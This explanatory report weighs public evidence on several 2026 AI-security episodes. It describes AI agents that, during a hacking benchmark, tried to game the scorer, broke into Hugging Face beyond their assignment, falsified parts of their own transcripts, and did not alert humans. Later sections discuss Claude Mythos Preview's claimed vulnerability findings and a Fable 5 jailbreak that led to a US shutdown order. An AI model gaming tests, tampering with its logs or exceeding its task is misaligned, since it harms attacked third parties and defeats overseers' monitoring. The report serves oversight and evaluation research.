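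The investigators tested whether OpenAI had given them enough evidence. During the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They took 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the selection for the transcripts of the agents that had written those 15. They found only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the selection covered about 30% of the activity. It then invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

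With the fuller set, the investigators identified a likely author for 99 of 100 random messages. That result is still compatible with about 5% of messages coming from agents outside the set, but this gap is much smaller than the earlier one. The extra transcripts also changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts.

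The investigators could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered about 5% of the attacking agents. It often accepted an agent's point of view uncritically. One agent, for example, had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless test, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues write that they cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them. They checked what they could by hand, but a model from another company would have been better for at least some of the work.

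OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the engagement. For example, it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 to protect trade secrets. The investigators kept one safeguard, a statement on the first page that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the report said so. They also admitted that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some drafting and editing decisions. Because both OpenAI and the investigators had reasons to soften findings that embarrass the company, those findings are more credible than the ones that flatter it.

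### Where the accounts differ

The two reports mostly agree, but they differ about why the agents attacked. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many agents believed their tasks were impossible and had already worked out how to produce the secret codes that would count as answers. They held back because they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the codes.

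The investigators had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. Nobody checked these classifications carefully, but they suggest that OpenAI described a real motive and left out a more important one.

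The accounts of tampering are harder to reconcile. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which agents had falsified some of the recorded actions or results. Both could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different records from the ones it gave the investigators, but neither report establishes this. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments in falsification, but they could have missed subtler ones, so whether the records differ matters to anyone who relies on such logs as evidence.

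Reported figures about the test itself, ExploitGym, are also inconsistent. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. OpenAI reported that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. If the creators' estimate applies equally to the tasks, at least 269 are impossible to solve in the intended way, and models must have received credit for about 70 of those. OpenAI's version of the test did not check the method, so this could have happened. If so, some ExploitGym scores overstate how well models do the task the test was designed to measure.

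The transcripts in the joint report also show agents writing that the attack was outside their assignment, and sometimes questioning whether it was ethical, before joining in. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did so. The transcripts undermine a reassuring interpretation that had spread in July, that the AI was just completing a task and, as Fortune (2026) put it, "didn't know it was hacking."

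No outside party verified OpenAI's most reassuring claims. OpenAI wrote that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, and that in preliminary experiments these safeguards made models over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during the test. The investigators thought the commercial filters would probably have blocked many of the actions, but the agreement did not allow them to examine this.

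### Reception and consequences

The two cases gave outsiders very different grounds for belief:

| Claim | GTG-1002 | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| A break-in happened | Anthropic's word; targets unnamed | Confirmed by the victim and by OpenAI |
| AI did most of the work | Anthropic's private logs | Hugging Face's timeline; transcripts read by outside investigators |
| Who was responsible | Anthropic's assessment, method undisclosed | OpenAI's admission and the matching traces |

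Security specialists treated the Hugging Face incident as established fact. Within a week of OpenAI's admission, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), a guide for security managers that called the incident the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack. Specialists also noted that the agents' techniques were mostly familiar, as Beaumont had said of GTG-1002. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concluded from this that organizations should keep up their ordinary defences, whereas Beaumont had taken the familiar techniques as a reason to doubt that Anthropic's report was worth much.

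Critics questioned OpenAI's conduct rather than its honesty. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the incident to the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped onto the early internet in 1988 and whose creator was convicted under that law. He also thought the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, was more forgiving. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, he said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

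In September Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the break-in. On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the FTC's inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, which suggests that the disclosure did not prompt it.

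The Decoder reported that METR used the incident to argue for a permanent arrangement in which AI companies systematically log such episodes and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. OpenAI cooperated voluntarily, and the next company might refuse.

People are readier to believe a confession than an accusation, which may help explain why OpenAI was believed and Anthropic was doubted. OpenAI admitted something that damaged it, while Anthropic blamed a foreign government and could present itself as the company that had stopped the attack. OpenAI also published much more evidence than Anthropic did, but people might have believed it with far less.

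OpenAI also had an easier job because the attackers were its own agents. It had records of nearly everything they did, and it could shut them down without worrying that they would read its report. Anthropic saw only the part of the campaign that passed through Claude. The attackers were human spies who could learn from anything Anthropic published, and the victims may have wanted to stay anonymous.

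By July 2026, developers had also spent months publishing evidence of what newer models could do, and an attack by AI agents was no longer hard for readers to imagine. Even Anthropic's sparse report might have met less resistance then than in November 2025.

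## Claude Mythos Preview and its undisclosed vulnerabilities

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. It kept the model from general release and could describe hardly any of the flaws, because attackers could have used the descriptions before anyone had repaired the software. Unlike the logs behind Anthropic's espionage report, the details of these flaws were supposed to become public as repairs came out, so outsiders could check more of the April claims as the year went on.

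### The April claims

Writing for Anthropic, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write exploits for them. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to do something the software should prevent, such as taking control of the computer. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. When the researchers had it attack flaws in the part of Firefox that runs web-page programs, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview for an exploit overnight and found a working one in the morning.

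*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this skill at building exploits as one of the main reasons for limiting access to the model. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered the model to selected defenders so that they could repair important software before other developers released similar models. About 50 organizations took part at first. The launch partners listed in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* include Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which also introduced the model to large potential customers.

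The technical post contained some evidence that anyone could check. In one example, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used mainly on servers. A file-sharing service had room for 96 bytes of an incoming message but accepted up to 400, so an attacker could overwrite 304 bytes of neighbouring memory and take over the machine. A programmer can confirm the mistake by reading the code. Carlini and colleagues also reported that the model found the flaw and built the attack with no human help after the initial request, which is harder to confirm.

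The researchers gave the model 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025 so they could show more elaborate attacks safely. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and exploited more than half of them. The researchers wrote up two of these successes, which may overstate the model's ability because they chose the most impressive ones. In a few cases, the model also referred to attacks that others had already published.

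Carlini and colleagues also reported that several thousand scans of Linux produced no successful attack from outside the machine, and that the model could not turn a flaw in one cloud-computing program into a working exploit. They disclosed that the Firefox test ran without the browser's sandbox, which normally confines a web page.

Anthropic also published a system card describing a "striking leap" in test scores over Opus 4.6. According to flyingpenguin's security blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, the 244-page card gives no count of the unknown flaws, and the claim of "thousands" appears only in the technical post and the Glasswing announcement. The complaint is fair because readers would expect a system card to contain the evidence for a developer's main claim.

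Software maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws by 7 April. For the rest, the public had to rely on Anthropic, which relied on the model's own severity ratings. Security contractors paid by Anthropic checked 198 of the reports, agreeing exactly with the model's rating in 89% of cases and coming within one level in 98%. If the other findings held up equally well, Carlini and colleagues wrote, Anthropic had found more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones.

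Anthropic first sent the contractors the flaws that looked most severe, so the sample of 198 was not random. A random sample of that size would have been large enough to support that projection, with a margin of error of about four percentage points.

### Hash commitments

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that withholding details made some of their claims difficult to verify. As a partial remedy, they published hash commitments for 15 secret documents. A hash commitment works like this:

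1. Anthropic saves the finished report as a computer file.
2. It runs the file through SHA-3, a public formula that turns any file into a code of fixed length. The version Anthropic used in April gives 56 characters. Changing one comma in the report would produce a completely different code.
3. It publishes the code and keeps the file.
4. After the maintainers have fixed the flaw, it publishes the file. Anyone can run SHA-3 on the file and see whether the code matches.

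Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the code to the report, so attackers could only use the code to check whether they had guessed the whole file exactly. Anthropic can't swap in a better report later, because finding two files with the same code would take around 2^112 attempts.

A match proves that Anthropic had the file when it published the code, but not that the flaw is severe or even exists. Carlini and colleagues noted that, judging by the codes alone, the files "could be empty".

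Hash commitments can also mislead if the speaker chooses which files to reveal. Someone who commits to 100 forecasts and later reveals only the ten that came true will look like an excellent forecaster to anyone who doesn't know about the other 90. The audience therefore needs to know how many files there are and when the speaker must reveal them all.

Anthropic published 15 codes, each for a file on an undisclosed flaw, and promised to release each file within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. It didn't publish the reporting dates, so outsiders couldn't work out the exact deadlines. If Anthropic had sent every report by 7 April, every deadline would have fallen by 20 August. On 17 July, Anthropic's post still listed all 15 codes, including one for a flaw in an encryption library that had become public on the day of the announcement.

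Opening all 15 would not show that thousands of other flaws exist, or that those flaws are as serious. Anthropic could have put all its reports in a numbered list, published a single code for the whole list, and let an outside referee inspect 100 entries chosen at random. If all 100 had described real flaws, the referee could have been 95% confident that at least 97% of the full list did.

In May Anthropic launched a much larger ledger of codes, which had 7,349 entries by November. According to its *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic never removes a code, even when it withdraws the finding. This makes it easier to notice if Anthropic opens only some of the codes. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before opening it, outsiders can't tell whether the finding was wrong, a duplicate or just reworded. They also can't use the ledger to find out what happened to the 15 April documents, because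 its codes come from a longer version of SHA-3 and from files with a different layout.

The ledger's dates are weak evidence. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) says that the date beside each code comes from its own records and may be earlier than the day it computed the code. For example, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC · wolfssl/wolfssl* describes a flaw that let attackers forge signatures in wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library. Anthropic dates the commitment to 5 April and the reveal to 20 May, but it didn't announce the ledger until 22 May. The public therefore has no evidence that the code existed while the file was still secret.

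The sealed wolfSSL file contains only a title, the project's name, the type of flaw and two severity ratings. The fields for the description and technical details are empty, but the title is specific enough to identify the flaw. The detailed analysis that Anthropic now displays beside the file wasn't part of the commitment. It describes wolfSSL's repair, so Anthropic probably wrote at least some of it later.

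### Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute

Outside evidence about the model's hacking ability appeared within about a week of the announcement. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI, ran its own exercises and described the model in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* as "a step up over previous frontier models" in a field that was already improving quickly. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Today reported that no model had completed the attack before, and that Mythos Preview had a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking tasks.

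In May the institute tested a newer version of the model, which completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

The rise from three successes to six could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least that much better about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is more convincing evidence of improvement.

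The institute designed its own tests and wasn't selling the model, so its results deserve more weight than Anthropic's. The institute's results support the claim that Mythos Preview could carry out long, multi-stage attacks. They don't show how many unknown flaws the model had found, and success in a simulation doesn't show how it would do against a real company whose staff notice the attack and respond.

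### The sceptics and the small models

Many sceptics accepted that the model could find flaws but doubted that it was much better than models anyone could already use. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, makes this case in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* He pointed out that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 previously unknown flaws. On a well-known security test, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which he considered solid incremental progress. He concluded that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone independent has verified them.

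Newport was right that the model did not introduce a new kind of ability. But a modest gain at each step can make a large difference to a long attack. If an attack requires ten steps in a row, a model with a 66.6% chance of succeeding at each step would complete it about 2% of the time, and one with an 83.1% chance would complete it about 16% of the time. These percentages are test scores, not success rates per step, but the example shows how Newport's figures could fit with Anthropic's report of 181 Firefox exploits compared with two.

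Sceptics also relied on an experiment by AISLE, an AI security company. Its researcher Stanislav Fort gave the FreeBSD code containing the flaw to eight cheap models that anyone can download, and all eight found the flaw. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) cites AISLE's work as a reason to doubt how much of an advance Mythos Preview was. A reader who commented on Newport's post said that he had cited the same experiment twice, as though two groups had done it.

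That reader also quoted a caveat from AISLE's own report. AISLE had given the models the faulty function, often with hints, and acknowledged that the results were an upper bound on what the models could achieve without help. Most of the work in finding a flaw is working out where to look. In a program with 10,000 functions and one real flaw, a model that wrongly flagged 5% of the sound functions would produce about 500 false reports.

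AISLE answered that a well-designed search system narrows the problem in much the same way, and that Anthropic's did too. This is partly true. Anthropic had Claude rank the files in each program by how likely they were to contain flaws, then assigned each copy of the model to one file. But a whole file is much more to search than one function with a hint. Anthropic needed a thousand runs on OpenBSD, another operating system, at a total cost of just under $20,000, to find a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen lesser ones. AISLE showed that people with cheap models and good search tools might find some of the same flaws, but not that the cheap models could find them alone or build the exploits.

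Anthropic's defenders had a good answer to the complaint about secrecy. The maintainers, who most needed to act, received the reports privately and didn't have to take the company's word. They could check the claims themselves by reading the faulty code or running the demonstration attack, where there was one. Newport's rule suits newspaper readers, who had little to do about Mythos Preview.

The reply is weaker for organizations outside Glasswing, which used the same software but had no reports to read. More public evidence would also not have resolved the objection in Schneier on Security that Anthropic alone was deciding which critical systems got defended first, and that people who rely on a hospital or power grid would suffer if it missed something.

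### What maintainers received

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May in *Project Glasswing* (2026), which reported that the company's partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Outsiders can't check that total, but Anthropic also gave some results for named companies, which could have contradicted them. It said Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. It also said Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

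The public record is better for open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Anthropic's count for these projects also shows how slowly a reported flaw becomes a repaired one:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, reported with no outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |

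The November figures cover other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls reported flaws "disclosed", but Coopersmith (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that this means telling the maintainers privately, not telling the public.

Between the two dates, the number of reported flaws grew more than six times as fast as that of known repairs. Anthropic misses some repairs because maintainers don't always announce them. But it admitted that the model was adding to an already overloaded system, and that some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly.

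The May report also weakened the April claim about severity. By then reviewers, nearly all of them from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved a high or critical rating. Anthropic adjusted its projection accordingly. It expected nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 open-source flaws that the model had rated high or critical to keep one of those ratings, far fewer than the contractors' 89% agreement had implied.

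In November the dashboard again showed a flattering 88% exact agreement on 1,868 findings. This comparison includes only findings on the ledger, which Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic prioritises severe flaws, so findings that reviewers downgraded are probably less likely to appear there. Even in this favourable sample, the firms agreed with only 170 of the 302 critical ratings (56%) and lowered most of the rest to high.

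Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck checked the ledger about three weeks after it opened. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, he found that it listed only 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic had referred to 88 published advisories. Ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline and were still secret. The FreeBSD flaw, the best-known example from April, was missing. Garrity also criticized Anthropic for giving severity ratings without the underlying scores, such as the one for how easily an attacker could reach the flaw, so readers couldn't see why Claude and the reviewers disagreed.

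Garrity also noticed that some fixes predated Anthropic's reports. AISLE, for example, had found a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic counts real flaws like this one as valid even though they are not new discoveries. Its 94% success rate in November therefore measures how often the model described a real flaw, whether or not anyone else already knew about it.

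Anthropic had corrected some of this by November. The dashboard now included the FreeBSD flaw and 95 public entries, out of the 230 that Anthropic's findings had received in the main international catalogue of flaws. Anthropic also explained that three of its totals had fallen since October, mainly because many reported findings were duplicates. It sensibly lets maintainers request another 14 days if they are making progress, but outsiders still can't tell an agreed extension from a missed deadline.

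In July, outsiders also received mathematical evidence. The Hacker News (2026) reported an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that the US standards institute NIST was considering to protect against attacks by quantum computers. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that HAWK would be much weaker if a certain hidden symmetry existed, but their work did not yet affect HAWK itself. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found the symmetry. As with Anthropic's lattice papers in November, cryptographers can verify the mathematics but not how much of the work the model did.

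### The April claims after seven months

By early November, outsiders could judge some of the April claims much better than others.

| Claim in April | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds serious unknown flaws in widely used software | Confirmed | Public repairs to FreeBSD, wolfSSL and many other projects |
| It builds exploits far better than Opus 4.6 | Confirmed, except for the exact margin | The UK tests and two academic benchmarks |
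| It found thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws | Open, but likely | Outside firms had given about 1,400 findings on the ledger one of these ratings |
| More than a thousand flaws were critical | Weakened | The firms had rated only 189 findings on the ledger critical |
| Its severity ratings are reliable | Weakened | Only 62% of its high and critical ratings held up in May |
| It can exploit every major operating system and browser | Open | The public record covers only open-source software |
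| People without security training can use it to build exploits | Open | Anecdotes about Anthropic's own engineers |
| The 15 sealed documents describe real flaws | Open | All still sealed on 17 July |

The totals of 1,400 and 189 will probably rise, because outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the possible flaws. The totals also include flaws found by other Claude models, so some of those flaws aren't evidence for the April claim. Anthropic had supported the development of both benchmarks, one of which was ExploitGym, the test OpenAI's agents tried to cheat on in July. The British tests are therefore better evidence of the model's skill at attacking.

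Anthropic was right about what the model could do but too confident about how serious its findings were. The British results and the repairs make it very unlikely that Mythos Preview is little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks, as Newport thought possible in April. But the sceptics were right not to accept the severity figures, which fell when reviewers checked a larger sample.

### Once other models caught up

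Anthropic had justified Glasswing by predicting that other developers would soon have similar models, and this quickly came true. Within weeks, Schneier on Security noted that OpenAI was withholding GPT-5.4-Cyber from the general public for the same reason. By May the British institute was comparing Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which did worse than the newer version of Mythos. In September OpenAI rated its model Astra at the highest level of cyber danger.

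OpenAI's similar announcement only modestly supports Anthropic's claims, since OpenAI may also benefit if people think its models are powerful. But it made Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview less important, because attackers who couldn't get that model might get a similar one elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledged in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models.

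Anthropic responded by widening access in stages. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, added about 150 organizations. Later that month the US government issued an order against two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By 21 August Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 through its security product, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), which also announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for qualified security professionals, according to a note added to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). OpenAI had adopted a similar arrangement for Astra.

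These arrangements work only while the developer controls the model. With an open model, which anyone can download and run, nobody can decide who gets access or switch the safeguards back on. The AISLE experiment showed that small open models could already recognize some of the flaws when given the right code. If an open model becomes able to find and exploit flaws by itself, the value of Glasswing's head start will depend on how many flaws have been repaired by then. In early November, 4,458 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers had no known repair.

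## The US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on national-security grounds but gave no public reasons. Anthropic asked for the evidence. Stan (2026) wrote in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the order was apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

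Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same system with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked most cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing could use it. The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting Fable 5 to do what its safeguards should have blocked.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump issues an executive order on voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government |
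| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | Commerce sends its letter; Anthropic shuts both models down worldwide |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
| 26 June | Commerce lets a list of trusted organizations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

### How a rule about foreigners removed the models for everyone

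The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", "wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Under American export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The order therefore applied to foreigners both inside the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees.

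CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that Lutnick had not ordered a general shutdown. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could have blocked foreign internet addresses quickly, but that would have missed foreigners in the United States. Many customers also reached the models through their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that an internal tool or automated agent could pass a foreign employee's request to a restricted model without the employee logging in to Anthropic.

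Reddie (2026) remarks in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown did give American customers a reason to complain, but the technical explanation is enough to account for it.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The first allows temporary controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. The second lets the Commerce Department require a licence when a product might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. He could use both by sending a private letter to one company, without publishing any evidence.

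Mayer Brown noted that the department had for years told companies that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. The bill suggests that some legislators thought the department did not already have that power. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority.

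### What each side said

Anthropic replied the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details and that the government had offered only "verbal evidence" of a possible jailbreak. The company had reviewed a demonstration, which it said exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find without a jailbreak.

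Officials gave their side mainly through journalists and social media. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, wrote that they had acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to ARY News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown* (2026). Kirsten Davies, a Pentagon official, also backed the order on the record, according to *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026). Most of the others spoke anonymously, including one who told Axios, "They screwed us," as quoted in The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*.

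Only the people who dealt with Amodei know whether he refused outright or thought there was little to fix. The unnamed officials also accused Anthropic of disregarding the executive order of 2 June by releasing Fable 5 before a new federal clearinghouse could review it, and of having known that a jailbreak was possible. Outsiders can partly assess these two accusations.

The first accusation is weak, because cooperation under the order was voluntary and the White House had not yet launched its clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It did so in July, according to Moussouris, a security specialist. Anthropic also says that the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The second accusation is true but unremarkable, because Anthropic had said at launch that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. The public could not tell from either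 accusation how dangerous this jailbreak was.

### The Amazon report

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on the day Commerce lifted the controls, names Amazon researchers as the source of the jailbreak report that led to the order. This is the best evidence about who reported the jailbreak. A person familiar with the matter had already told Reuters that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns with senior officials. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Jassy had called the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Amazon would not confirm any conversation.

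Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sold access to its models, so it stood to lose money if Fable 5 went offline. This makes its concern more credible than a similar complaint from a company with no money at stake. But Amazon also builds competing models, and Jassy may not have expected a worldwide shutdown.

The fullest public accounts of the report came from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security. Fortune reported that Anthropic had asked her to review it, and she wrote for Luta Security that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. The researchers had tested the models on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Finding a planted flaw is a fair test of a model's skill but doesn't endanger anyone's software. Press reports summarized by Mayer Brown had described something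 more alarming, a way to find previously unknown flaws and write working attacks.

On 30 June Anthropic disclosed that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Its first statement had left this out. The company said it had then given the same task to eight other models, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight had produced the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing in this case that they could not get elsewhere.

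Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had chosen Moussouris as a reviewer. Her account is still useful because she put her professional reputation behind claims that Amazon's researchers could contradict.

The government also had a reasonable argument that neither account fully addresses. Getting Fable 5 to find flaws that every model can find did not show whether the same jailbreak would have unlocked the skills that only Fable 5 had. Apart from its safeguards, Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. On 9 June a tester at Britain's AI Security Institute had also reported "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. An official who then heard that Amazon had got past the safeguards could sensibly have wanted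 to know how much Amazon had unlocked.

Anthropic replied that its safeguards deliberately block many harmless requests to leave a safety margin, and that Amazon's researchers had bypassed them only for requests within that margin. This is plausible, but to confirm it, outsiders would need to see the jailbreak tried on much harder tasks, and Anthropic's post gives no such results.

The argument for caution was also strongest on the first evening, when officials knew least. By 15 June, Anthropic's technical staff were meeting officials at the Commerce Department. A pause of a few days to test the jailbreak properly would have been much easier to defend than the 18-day pause.

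### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to stop the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets an answer from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Moussouris had argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defenders. She was right about the second point. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would also block more harmless requests during ordinary programming, though it did not say how many. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of Fable 5's return, users were complaining about restricted programming tasks and blocked questions on basic biology.

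Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing for joint research. It described some of these commitments as a continuation of existing work. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments. The promises go well beyond fixing one jailbreak, so officials may have used the order to get cooperation they already wanted.

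Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If they thought so of the old safeguards, the department's own experts seem to have been less worried than the order implied. But this is Anthropic's summary of their opinion, and strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

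Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily people can find out about it.

Such a scale might have helped in June, when the two sides had no agreed way to decide whether the jailbreak was minor. The result would depend heavily on how users combined the scores. Suppose each criterion runs from 0 to 3. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools but is widely known and easy to use might score 0, 0, 3 and 3. Adding these gives 6 out of 12, which looks moderately serious, while multiplying them gives zero. Multiplying makes more sense for the first criterion, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing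 new is harmless however many people know about it.

### Reactions

More than 125 security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They included Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, and Vinh Nguyen, a former AI official at the National Security Agency. Bruce Schneier also signed, although his blog had questioned how much of an advance Mythos Preview was. The signatories argued that other models could do the same work, and that the order took good tools away from defenders while Chinese open models were only months behind.

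The signatures on the letter are good evidence of what security specialists thought of the policy, but they add little to Moussouris's account of the jailbreak. Moussouris, who also signed, was apparently the only outside expert who had read the report.

Some critics of the order also blamed Anthropic. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thought the government's case was absurd once the details came out. But he also thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when officials asked, and that a government claiming an emergency deserves some deference until outsiders can examine its reasons. Withdrawing the model for a few days while disputing the evidence would have been a sensible compromise, and might have avoided a formal order.

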